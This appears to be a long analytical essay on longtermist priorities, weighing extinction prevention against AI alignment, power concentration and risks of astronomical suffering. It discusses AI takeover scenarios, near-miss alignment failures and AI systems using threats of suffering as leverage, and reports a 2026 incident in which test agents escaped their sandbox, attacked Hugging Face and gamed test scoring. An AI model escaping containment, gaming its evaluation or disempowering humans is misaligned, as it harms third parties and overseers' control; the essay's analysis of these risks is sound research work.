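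In comments on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, William MacAskill says that AI safety is about who guides the future rather than whether there is one, since AI would settle space in essentially every case where it disempowered humanity. He gives a less than 1% chance that some event before 2100 will stop life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and an over 50% chance that an event will meaningfully change the long-term value of Earth's civilisation. He lowers the second figure somewhat to account for effects that nobody can predict, but still thinks the difference between the two is large.

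MacAskill also expects people to survive most AI takeovers. Sustaining today's civilisation takes about one part in 10 trillion of the Solar System's resources, so a few AI systems with a slight preference for keeping humans alive would be enough. That preference might come from concern for people, a promise made while gaining power, or scientific curiosity. He puts the chance that humanity survives past 2100 after losing control at above 50%, perhaps 80%. Another commenter replies that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result.

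AI systems could also become able to wipe out humanity before they can support themselves, since releasing a virus takes less ability than running mines, power stations and chip factories without human workers. In that case, a takeover attempt might leave neither people nor working AI systems, and work to contain early, weaker systems would protect against much the same loss as work on pandemics.

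### If other civilisations would take our place

Pandemic and nuclear work might also matter less if the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, the universe loses little value if humanity never settles space, because other civilisations would eventually use most of the same resources and do about as much good with them. In a quantitative version, they would use 84% of the resources humanity would have used and create 90% as much value per unit, replacing about 75% of the value of our future. Preventing human extinction would then have only about a quarter of its usual long-term value, while aligning a civilisation that is going to spread from Earth would keep all of its value.

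The version's simple model makes the comparison more precise. It assumes that alignment has a 50% chance of success, that an aligned civilisation always spreads into space, and that a misaligned AI system does so half the time but creates nothing of value there. It also assumes that a given amount of effort changes the odds of any outcome by the same proportion. The table shows the relative value of extra effort.

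| Work | No replacement | Others replace 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear war and pandemics | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Making Earth's spacefaring civilisation aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Preventing misaligned AI from spreading into space | 0 | 0.12 |

Alignment goes from just under twice as valuable as nuclear and pandemic work to about seven times as valuable. With only a 1% chance of success, it goes from about 4 times to about 16 times. Stopping misaligned AI from spreading becomes worthwhile because it would take resources that others could have used well. Some AI safety work may also lose value. Containing early AI systems mostly prevents extinction without making a later civilisation better aligned, so it loses value along with nuclear and pandemic work.

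All these inputs are speculative. The 90% figure is a guess, with a central 80% interval of 25% to 200%. If other civilisations would do more than about 1.2 times as much good per unit as ours, humanity's absence would be an improvement in this model. The 84% figure also relies on a form of evidential decision theory in which our choices determine what exact copies of us elsewhere do. A funder who gives the 75% figure a one in five chance of being right, and otherwise expects no replacement, should lower the long-term value of pandemic and nuclear work by only 15%. The hypothesis also doesn't affect the value of protecting people alive today.

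### Should all the money go to alignment?

On most of the estimates above, AI is the largest single extinction risk. Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about probabilities, but both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share only when allocating $50 billion in a hypothetical world that had spent nothing on catastrophic risks.

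A programme that addresses a larger risk can also be less effective and still do as much good. If AI carries a 10% risk and pandemics carry 1%, money spent on AI only has to remove a tenth as large a fraction of its risk to do equally well. Even a one in ten chance that alignment research works as well as pandemic research would make the two equal in expectation, before counting any effect on later centuries.

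But nobody knows whether funding for alignment meets even that low standard. Engineers can test whether an air filter works, but an alignment method that works on today's systems may fail on much more capable ones. If no amount of research would help, the size of the risk isn't a reason to fund alignment research.

Returns also diminish as a field grows. Under Ord's rule that the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its size, his own estimates would give AI three times as much as engineered pandemics, and the superforecasters' estimates would give it 38 times as much. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave 18.4% of its grant money to work on risks from advanced AI and 4.0% to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. The next grant should therefore go to pandemics by Ord's estimates, but to AI by the superforecasters'. This comparison covers only one foundation, not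 the world's spending, but it shows that a funder could think AI is the greatest risk and still give the next dollar to something else.

People in the field already see alignment as less neglected than it was. Respondents at the February 2026 summit leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected human-level AI by 2032 wanted to spend more. Those who expected it later wanted to spend less. But 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on preventing a small group of people from using AI to seize power. MacAskill estimated in May 2026 that people in effective altruism and AI safety still devoted 10 to 100 times as much money and quality-adjusted labour to AI safety as to the danger of such a seizure.

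### From extinction to other risks from AI

Hutchinson thinks longtermists have shifted their focus over the last few years from human extinction to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. She offers three reasons. Alignment looks more promising than people expected, because AI systems understand vague human requests well and people can usually understand their failures. AI has progressed fast but continuously, which gives ambitious people time to plan how to control it but may not give governments time to react. The American federal government has also resisted safety legislation and become less respectful of the separation of powers.

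She is not sure how far these reasons justify the change. She suspects that people also emphasise power concentration because their allies find it more plausible than extinction, and because American politics has made it feel urgent. She argues that the effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade, whereas extinction is permanent. A dictator with AI might last much longer than earlier ones, especially if technology made him immortal, but rapid technological change could also lead to his overthrow. She now gives somewhat more priority than before to risks that would not cause extinction, but worries that she is partly following fashion.

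One commenter objects that people who expect extinction risk to become very low later often rely on space settlement, which could make political systems and ideas as durable as humanity itself. A bad regime might then become permanent too. This is a good reason to doubt that extinction is the only permanent outcome funders can affect, though it doesn't show that they can predict which regimes will last.

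Hutchinson adds that further work on alignment may have become less useful because of earlier success and because more people now work on it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Smartmania, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and game it. Their motive was intelligible, as Hutchinson would expect, but they still attacked a real company.

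Two months later the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). That month the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving thought this was too little, because the companies could stop on their own. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

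The July attack is a reason to think that much of the risk from misaligned AI remains, but it is weaker evidence about what more money would achieve. If researchers know how to prevent such behaviour but lack the staff to do it, funding them could be very effective. If companies release systems before anyone has made them safe, funding regulation or efforts to slow development may do more than funding another alignment laboratory. If neither approach is likely to work in time, the funder may do better with protective equipment and air filtration, which would help against some attacks by AI and against ordinary pandemics.

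## Is humanity's survival good in expectation?

Preventing extinction benefits the long-term future only if that future would be good on balance. Suppose 99% of the futures in which humanity survives are worth +1, the other 1% are worth −k, and extinction is worth zero. The expected value of survival is then

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × k

which is positive only if k is below 99. If a bad future is a hundred times as bad as a good one is good, survival is bad in expectation, even though 99 out of every 100 surviving futures are good.

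### How the verdict changes

Suppose the future is bad with probability p and otherwise good, and a bad future is k times as bad as a good one is good. Survival is then good in expectation when k is less than (1 − p)/p. That limit is 9 when p is 10%, and 999 when p is 0.1%.

The size of k depends on both how much suffering a bad future would contain and how heavily we weigh suffering against happiness. In the table, a bad future contains as much suffering as a good one contains happiness, so k equals the moral weight we give to suffering.

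| Chance of a bad future | Weight of 1 | Weight of 10 | Weight of 100 | Weight of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.899 | −0.001 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 | −9.01 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.1 | −9.1 | −99.1 |

Good futures may contain some suffering too. If they contain one unit of suffering for every hundred units of happiness, someone who gives suffering 100 times as much weight as happiness will think the good futures have no net value, so she will never consider survival good in expectation, however unlikely the bad futures are. Risk-averse decision rules like Pettigrew's also give more weight to the worst futures.

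In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) asks how good the future would be if humanity survives to some chosen date, counting animals and digital minds as well as people. He notes that Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking the future would be good, but said only that our descendants might make it so.

Some reasons to prevent extinction, such as saving everyone now alive, don't depend on whether humanity's survival is good in expectation. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo discusses philosophers who also value humanity's existence for its own sake.

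### What future people will care about

The fullest defence of survival is *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018). They first imagine today's world spreading across space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and there are at least 100 million insects and spiders for every human. In their model, this future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals more weight, so a creature with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a thousandth as much instead of a millionth.

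Because this result is so fragile, Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on a general argument about what the people or AI systems in control of the future will want. Those agents might want what we would want after long reflection, care about things that don't matter to us, or want the exact opposite of what we want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is very unlikely. Even an AI system that cared only about making paperclips would not be opposed to happiness in itself.

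Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to deliberately create happiness much more often than misery. They also expect deliberate effort to produce far more happiness or misery per unit of resources than the side effects of other activities do. So even if many futures are somewhat bad, the value of the good ones should be much further from zero. They conclude that survival is good in expectation on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on strongly downside-focused ones.

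DiGiovanni critiqued their article, as did Pilz, Bergman, Liew and colleagues in *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*. DiGiovanni agrees that future people will probably know more and have more time to reflect, but doubts that this is enough to make the future good. Societies that value survival and growth tend to outlast those that don't, so their descendants may spread life widely, with the best intentions, even if much of that life involves suffering.

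The two sides also draw different lessons from our treatment of animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people to abolish or reform factory farming as moral concern grows and alternatives to meat become cheaper. DiGiovanni finds this plausible but points out that anyone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong. Digital minds might be neglected as farmed animals are, because they would be even less like us and might be very useful. Pilz and colleagues imagine scientists simulating billions of years of evolution, or companies selling violent games whose characters can feel pain.

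Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that even a little concern for such minds could prevent much of their suffering, because their owners could probably avoid most of it without losing much productivity. That seems reasonable, but only if people recognise that the minds can suffer and competition doesn't make even a small loss of productivity hard to accept.

DiGiovanni also questions whether good futures would be so much better than neutral compared with how much worse than neutral bad ones would be. Many people think a really good future needs happiness, freedom, knowledge and genuine relationships all at once. A future that lacked one of these might be worth much less, whereas intense pain is terrible on its own. Creating value would then be harder than creating misery, and many attempts to make the future good would fall short. This objection doesn't apply to people who value only pleasure,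 since they don't think a good future needs this combination.

The disagreement is partly moral. If happiness and suffering count equally and we add them up, then for any paradise, a world where vast numbers of people live in torment would count as better if it also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering a larger but fixed weight doesn't avoid it, because a still larger number of barely good lives would outweigh the torment. DiGiovanni therefore favours views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering.

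Bergman argues for a similar position with a personal example. He would refuse a week of the worst possible torture no matter how much happiness he got in return, and he believes a perfectly rational person who cared only about her own experiences would refuse too. A common objection is that pain varies smoothly in intensity, so it seems arbitrary that enough happiness could outweigh one pain but no amount could outweigh a pain only slightly worse.

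Pilz and colleagues set out to criticise the claim that preventing extinction is good, but most of them still thought it was more likely true than false. One put the probability at 85%, another at 55% (assuming classical utilitarianism) and a third at 50%. A fourth gave 95% for preventing extinction by AI and 75% for other causes, because AI systems seem much more likely to pursue something valuable than to pursue suffering. The team had little background in the subject, so these figures are weak evidence about the future, but they suggest that the criticisms leave the question open.

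### Can we leave the decision to our descendants?

Another argument for survival is option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better knowledge. If our descendants learn that settling space would do more harm than good, they can choose not to, but extinction would remove that choice.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this benefit is real but small. Future people would need to understand the question better than we do, resist strong economic reasons to expand, and make sure nobody left anyway. People who could do all that would probably settle space fairly humanely, so their restraint would prevent relatively little suffering. The worst futures are more likely under cruel or indifferent rulers, who would have no wish to limit expansion.

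In a made-up example from the article, reflection could lead us to a downside-focused view or a balanced one, and either good or indifferent agents could control the future. Each possibility has a 50% chance.

| View we would reach after reflection | Indifferent agents settle space | Good agents settle space | Good agents can decide not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downside-focused | −100 | −10 | 0 |
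| Balanced | −5 | 100 | 100 |

If the two uncertainties are independent, the average value is −3.75 when good agents always settle space and −1.25 when they can decide not to. The option not to settle is therefore worth 2.5, but survival is still bad in expectation because the option doesn't change the case worth −100. Rozendal (2019) reaches the same general conclusion in the section *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* of *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*.

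DiGiovanni adds that people who had already spread through space might be unable to stop the resulting suffering, even if they came to regret it. Survival also gives bad rulers a chance to take permanent control. So option value matters most when those in power are willing to reconsider and the decision is still reversible. A funder who cares about option value has reason to help create those conditions as well as prevent extinction.

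### Suffering that exists without us

The value of extinction might not be zero, although the calculations so far have assumed it is. Animals would probably survive many of the catastrophes that could kill every human. Mogensen notes, for example, that an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to threaten species distantly related to humans. If most wild animals have bad lives, human extinction could leave a great deal of suffering that people might otherwise have reduced.

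People may already be reducing wild animal suffering by accident. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that each person's environmental impact prevents about 14 million years of insect life every year, assuming that there are about 10¹⁸ insects and that humans have reduced their number by about 10%. They warn that the methods behind such figures may be unsound. The estimate counts in favour of humanity's survival only if insects can suffer and their lives are bad on the whole.

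Space settlement could reverse this effect. A one in a million chance that people will put wildlife on a million planets like Earth, or run simulations on the same scale, adds one Earth's worth of wildlife in expectation. DiGiovanni therefore thinks survival would increase wild animal suffering in expectation, and doubts that future people would remove this suffering from nature by default. Many people who oppose factory farming also oppose interfering with wild animals.

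Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that future people might also relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, perhaps among beings whose moral importance we haven't yet recognised. If so, even someone with a downside-focused view might want humanity to survive. Their rough calculation assumes that future agents will spend 40 times as much on goals we would share after reflection as on the opposite goals. DiGiovanni accepts their other figures but thinks the ratio should be 10 at most, since people who try to help may spread life that includes suffering. At 10, the calculation favours extinction. Because changing one guess by a factor of four reverses the result, the calculation can't give much support to either side.

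If humanity died out, other civilisations might settle the space we would have settled. Suppose human settlement would be bad, and there is a 50% chance that others would settle the same region in our absence. Preventing human extinction would then reduce suffering only if their settlement would be more than twice as bad as ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect humans to be closer to our considered values than aliens or a species that evolved here later, but DiGiovanni sees no strong evidence of such a large difference. Later arrivals could also reach less of the universe, so they would have less opportunity to do harm.

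DiGiovanni does not recommend increasing extinction risk, even for people who think survival is bad in expectation. Trying to do so could cause other catastrophes, would be uncooperative towards people with different values, and would discredit work against suffering. He concludes that longtermists should give more priority to reducing s-risks and improving the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that such work would probably appeal more to people with very downside-focused views.

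### Are futures either wonderful or worthless?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, called Maxipok, that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that this rule ignores differences between OK outcomes.

They imagine a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but also make society more authoritarian, permanently lowering the value of the future by 5%. If surviving without this government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the future's expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Under Maxipok, we should choose the government even though it lowers expected value. The government would raise expected value only if it removed more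 than five percentage points of risk.

In the notation used earlier, the loss in S × ΔV outweighs the gain in ΔS × V. MacAskill and Assadi define S as the chance of avoiding any existential catastrophe, not just extinction.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and we could not produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this view Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

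One reason for optimism is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. People might become so rich that they want little more for themselves and use most of their resources for moral purposes. MacAskill and Assadi answer that these people might be wrong about morality and, for example, build endless temples to their god. Others might keep wanting more for themselves, or want to be richer than everyone else. A dictator could refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear that they would change his mind.

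Another argument is that there is a limit to how good a future can be. A hundred billion people living free and happy lives in an unspoiled environment might be close to that limit. Most futures without a catastrophe could then be nearly as good as possible. But a larger hell seems worse than a smaller one, so there may be no limit to how bad a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system is close to the upper limit, a hell that filled all of them could be over 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation if such a hell had a probability of more than about 1 in 10²².

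The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources may be over a thousand times as good as other likely uses, so any future that doesn't concentrate on them is almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them. Few people would also exchange ten years as good as their best moments for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years.

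Some uses of resources may be vastly better than others, but different groups might control different parts of space. If one group used its share in the best way and the others wasted theirs, the future's value would depend on the size of the first group's share. The future could then be anywhere from nearly worthless to nearly perfect, and a small change in that group's share would make a small but lasting difference.

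This makes improving the future look especially valuable when good and bad futures are almost equally likely. Suppose 60% of surviving futures are worth +1 and 40% are worth −1, for an average of 0.2. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.002. If survival is nearly certain, shifting one percentage point of probability from bad futures to good ones adds about 0.02, or ten times as much. With the original 99% and 1%, and bad futures worth −1, the same shift adds about twice as much as raising the chance of survival by one point.

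The most serious objection, from Hutchinson, is that extinction is permanent, while the effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can copy itself and check the copies against the original. Distances between stars might also make territory easy to defend, so the first division of space could last. They think lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction.

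They add that if only the end of civilisation had lasting effects, we shouldn't prioritise AI alignment either, since a civilisation of machines could continue after a takeover. Someone who uses the objection to defend all work on existential risk would therefore have to give up part of that work.

Their reply shows that lasting improvements are possible, but not that funders know how to bring them about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is generally easier to prevent a specific catastrophe this century than to improve the world millions of years from now, though they say they don't know how much easier. They advise funding both. If survival is otherwise nearly certain and the future is good on average, a programme with a one in ten chance of making the future permanently 1% better is worth as much as one that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival. Someone who doubts that the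 improvement would last, or isn't sure it would be an improvement, should lower that one in ten chance.

### The average future and the one a programme saves

Even if the average surviving future is good, a programme that prevents extinction could save futures that are worse than average. It makes a difference only where humanity would otherwise have died out, and whatever caused that danger may also affect what happens afterwards. For example, societies on the edge of a devastating war might be less cooperative if they survive than societies that were never close to one.

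Suppose there is a 90% chance that this century will be peaceful, with a 1% risk of extinction and a future worth +1 if humanity survives. There is a 10% chance of severe conflict, with a 40% risk of extinction and a future worth −0.5. The average surviving future is worth about 0.9. Now suppose a programme removes a tenth of the extinction risk in either case. It saves humanity with a probability of 0.09% in a peaceful century and 0.4% in a violent one. Its effect on expected value is

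0.0009 × 1 + 0.004 × (−0.5) = −0.0011

The programme is harmful in expectation, although the average surviving future is good. A programme that only deflects asteroids would instead save a future of roughly average value, because asteroids are no more likely to hit a violent society than a peaceful one.

A programme can also improve futures in which humanity would have survived anyway. In the example, also reducing the chance of severe conflict from 10% to 9.9% would be enough to make the programme good overall. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that many efforts to prevent extinction encourage international cooperation and help to prevent disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people but leave survivors. Such disasters could lead to worse values or a dangerous race to build AI. They roughly estimate the long-term benefit of preventing these disasters at about half that of preventing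 extinction. Rozendal concludes that preventing extinction could therefore be good even if the average surviving future were worse than extinction.

DiGiovanni accepts that these side effects count in favour of the programmes, but notes that someone who mainly wants cooperation could promote it directly. Programmes chosen for their effect on extinction are unlikely to be the best way to promote cooperation.

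Bergman gives only a 30% chance that lowering extinction risk while changing nothing else would be good, but a 75% chance that actual efforts to prevent extinction, taken together, are good. He tentatively concludes that work on AI alignment is worth supporting, while preventing a supervolcanic eruption might be useless or even harmful.

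## Which extinction programmes raise the risk of vast suffering, and which lower it?

A programme that prevents extinction can affect the risk of vast suffering in two ways. It makes it more likely that there will be a civilisation capable of causing such suffering, and it may change what that civilisation is like. Let q stand for the chance of an s-risk if humanity survives. The total chance of an s-risk is then

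S × q

If S is 90% and q is 1%, the total is 0.90%. Raising S to 91% without changing q raises the total to 0.91%. If the programme also lowers q to about 0.989%, the total stays at 0.90%, and any larger fall in q brings it below 0.90%.

Such a small improvement is enough because it applies to every case in which humanity would have survived anyway, while the extra point of survival adds only one case in a hundred. Here q has to fall by about 1.1% of its value, and the same would be true if q were 20%. A funder can therefore work out whether a programme raises or lowers the total without knowing how likely an s-risk is, but she needs to know q to judge how much the change matters. If q is 20%, an extra point of survival adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an s-risk instead of 0.01.

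The formula treats all s-risks as equally bad. Someone who thinks they differ greatly in size can replace q with the amount of suffering she expects if humanity survives, and the reasoning stays the same.

### How vast suffering could arise

Vast suffering could arise without anyone wanting it. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that a wide range of animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests that pain may be the simplest way to steer an agent's behaviour. A superintelligent AI system that needed billions of robots or software workers might make them feel pain for the same reason. Such workers, which researchers call suffering subroutines, might have little happiness to balance the pain. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive emotions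 encourage play and exploration, through which individuals gain skills and friends. On this theory, a system that needed its workers only to do their jobs would have more use for negative emotions than positive ones.

Economic competition could have a similar result even without a superintelligence in charge. If most workers were digital copies of human brains, and anxious copies were more productive than contented ones, firms that refused to use anxious copies would lose business to firms that did. The economist Robin Hanson expects such copies to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument works only if happiness and productivity coincide.

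Scientific research is another possible source of vast suffering. An AI system could simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study how they react to different situations, and then delete them. Nick Bostrom calls this "mindcrime".

Nobody knows whether software can suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, suffering subroutines may be rare. But if very simple programs can suffer, an AI system that didn't care about suffering would probably create enormous numbers of them.

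Some suffering would be deliberate. Public cruelty was entertainment in many past societies, and many people still want criminals to suffer. Advanced technology could let a torturer keep victims alive indefinitely. In one of Sotala and Gloor's scenarios, the creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some of those billions of owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty.

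Conflict between powerful AI systems could also lead to deliberately inflicted suffering, even if neither system was sadistic. If one system cares about suffering, its rival could threaten to create vast numbers of tormented minds unless the first gives up territory. The rival would gain nothing from the torment itself, but might carry out the threat to make its future threats credible.

A separate danger is a near miss, an AI system aligned closely enough to involve human values but flawed enough to produce great suffering. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) distinguishes near misses from AI that people control but use badly and from AI that nobody controls.

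Sotala and Gloor also discuss a reason for optimism from the writer Ben West, who thinks people usually cause suffering because it is the easiest way to get something else. Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, for example, and better technology might make other cruel practices unnecessary. This seems right for much of the suffering that is a by-product of economic activity, but it is less reassuring about threats and sadism, where the suffering is intended.

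### Pandemics, nuclear war and recovery

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) asks which programmes make sense on downside-focused views. He counts a view as downside-focused if it makes reducing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the greatest happiness. In one of his examples, the world stays as it is today in 10% of possible futures, and misery spreads through space in another 10%. Turning all of the first group into paradises would prevent far less suffering than making the spread of misery one percentage point less likely.

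Human extinction would keep people from causing suffering in space. It would also keep them from relieving any suffering there, but Gloor gives this possibility less weight because the observable universe seems empty.

But most pandemics and nuclear wars would not kill everyone. Gloor estimates that a large catastrophe of either kind would only delay space settlement in about 80% to 93% of cases. Unless the delay lasted millions of years, it would hardly change how much of the universe people could eventually reach. The effect of preventing such a catastrophe therefore depends on how likely it was to prevent settlement permanently, and on whether a rebuilt civilisation would be more likely than ours to cause vast suffering.

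Suppose a catastrophe is coming and civilisation would recover from it 87% of the time. Preventing it lowers the chance of an s-risk only if a rebuilt civilisation would be at least 15% more likely than ours to cause one, since 0.87 × 1.15 is about 1. This threshold rises to 25% at Gloor's lower figure of an 80% chance of recovery, and falls to 8% at a 93% chance.

Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would probably be worse, because the survivors might have worse values or more hostile politics. He isn't confident, partly because a shortage of fossil fuels might slow the return of advanced technology and spread power more evenly, with unclear effects on arms races. He tentatively concludes that the harm from a worse rebuilt civilisation would not outweigh the extra chance of settlement if civilisation never collapses, so preventing pandemics and nuclear war makes vast suffering somewhat more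 likely. This could easily be wrong, because nobody can tell whether a civilisation rebuilt after a nuclear war would be 5% or 30% more likely to cause an s-risk.

The effect may also be smaller than Gloor suggests. He says preventing all these catastrophes would make space settlement 10% to 20% more likely, which seems to treat a catastrophe as certain. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, preventing it raises the chance of settlement by about 0.7 to 2 percentage points.

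On a downside-focused view, these programmes look better if the catastrophes they prevent are less deadly. For example, preventing a nuclear war that would kill a tenth of humanity would barely change S but could lower q by avoiding the worse values and AI races mentioned earlier.

Refuges look worse, because they are meant to help people recover from catastrophes that kill almost everyone. Gloor, writing about recovery in general, thinks that making it more likely would be bad on a downside-focused view if it had no other effect. More futures would then contain a rebuilt civilisation, which may be more likely to cause an s-risk than ours is now. Suppose refuges raised the chance of recovery from 87% to 92%, and a rebuilt civilisation had a 1.2% chance of causing an s-risk. Refuges would then add 0.06 percentage points to the chance of an s-risk after each such catastrophe.

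Other preparations might only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway. If people could produce food without normal harvests, for instance, they might keep more of their knowledge and institutions, which might make the rebuilt civilisation safer.

Gloor thinks these programmes are unpromising ways to reduce suffering, but he doesn't conclude that anyone should oppose them. He thinks people with downside-focused views should cooperate with those who want humanity to survive.

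### Would an aligned AI system cause less suffering than a misaligned one?

Gloor judges AI alignment differently because a misaligned superintelligence could build a civilisation of its own. The effect of alignment on suffering therefore depends on whether that civilisation would contain more suffering than one shaped by an aligned system.

A misaligned system would probably be indifferent to suffering, so it would create suffering minds for even the slightest gain in efficiency. A system that cared about suffering might still run simulations or use workers that could suffer, but it would run fewer simulations and accept slightly less efficient workers. Sotala and Gloor add that an aligned superintelligence without rivals could stop others from causing suffering. Several misaligned systems might instead fight one another, and might need workers that could predict their rivals' behaviour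 and react quickly. Gloor thinks these abilities may be relevant to the development of sentience.

Alignment could also increase suffering. People value conscious life, so an aligned system would probably create many more minds than one that only maximised paperclips, and it might neglect some of them, such as animals in a simulated wilderness. The people it obeyed might be cruel or follow a hateful ideology. Rivals would also have a reason to threaten to cause suffering, because the system would try to prevent it. Leighton and Veldran (2026) warn in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that aligning AI with present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent.

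Even a benevolent goal could lead to suffering. Bostrom once suggested that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A system designed to maximise total happiness, if it took this figure literally, might send out robots that suffer because designing ones that don't would take longer.

Near misses make the comparison harder still. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, imagines an AI system that has a perfect description of human values but, because of a single sign error, minimises them instead of maximising them. It would fill space with torment. He compares this to an email from a member of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign staff, who called a fraudulent security warning "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

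Tomasik's other example is somewhat more realistic. People ask a system to create as many happy minds as possible, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. Each would suffer much less than the victims in the reversed-sign example, because the system wouldn't be optimizing for suffering, but there could be astronomical numbers of them.

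If nobody did any alignment research, AI systems would have goals unrelated to human values, and near misses would be very unlikely. Perfect alignment would rule them out. The risk must therefore be highest somewhere in between, and more research could raise or lower it depending on whether we have passed that point. Today's systems learn from human writing, and developers train them to follow human preferences, so misaligned systems may no longer have goals unrelated to human values, but this doesn't show whether we have passed the point of highest risk.

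Tomasik isn't sure that near misses would cause more suffering overall. A system that created depressed minds might still understand human values well enough to avoid causing the worst agony, while an indifferent system would have no reason to avoid it. Some near-miss systems might also misunderstand consciousness and create few minds that could suffer. But reversing human values would be so terrible that even a very small chance of it could make near misses worse in expectation.

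Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an s-risk is 3% under a misaligned system, 1% under an aligned one and 30% under a near miss. A programme that shifts one percentage point of probability from misalignment to alignment lowers the total chance of an s-risk by 0.02 percentage points. If a tenth of that point goes to near misses instead, the total rises by 0.009 points. The programme increases s-risk overall if more than about 7% of the point goes to near misses. Moving a full point from near misses to ordinary misalignment would lower the total by 0.27 points, so preventing near misses could reduce s-risk far more than making alignment more likely.

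Gloor expects most failed attempts at alignment to cause about as much suffering as a system with random goals, and a few to cause much more. He thinks that, on downside-focused views, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly beneficial if it pays little attention to those few failures, and very beneficial if it takes strong precautions against them.

One precaution is to keep AI systems corrigible, meaning that people can still correct them or shut them down. Developers could also start with a limited system that helps prevent arms races and leave the full description of human values until later, because a system without that description can't accidentally pursue the opposite of those values. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI system a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails a safety check. The fallback goal should not be to reduce suffering if there are rival systems, because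 the rivals could then threaten to cause it.

The advice to leave out human values is hard to apply to language models, which learn from human writing what people find terrible as well as what they want. Corrigibility avoids this problem, but it gives cruel owners as much control as kind ones.

### The programmes compared

For each programme, the table separates the effect on whether a civilisation spreads into space from the effect on what that civilisation is like. The entries for pandemics, nuclear war and alignment mostly follow Gloor, and the others extend his arguments and those of Tomasik and Sotala. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so even "moderate" confidence means only that the main arguments support the same conclusion.

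| Programme | Effect on whether a civilisation spreads | Effect on what it is like | Likely effect on s-risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics and nuclear war | More likely | Avoids worse values and politics after a disaster | Close to neutral, perhaps a small rise | Low |
| Refuges | More likely, through recovery | More futures after a collapse, though recovery may start from a better position | Small rise | Low |
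| AI alignment | Little change | Less indifference to suffering, but more near misses in some cases | Small fall, or a large one with precautions | Low, or moderate with precautions |
| Slower AI development | Little change | More time to find flaws and less pressure to race | Fall | Low to moderate |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Little change | Fewer wars and fewer threats carried out | Fall | Moderate |
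| Protection of digital minds | Little change | Less neglect and cruelty, but more victims in some near misses | Fall | Low to moderate |

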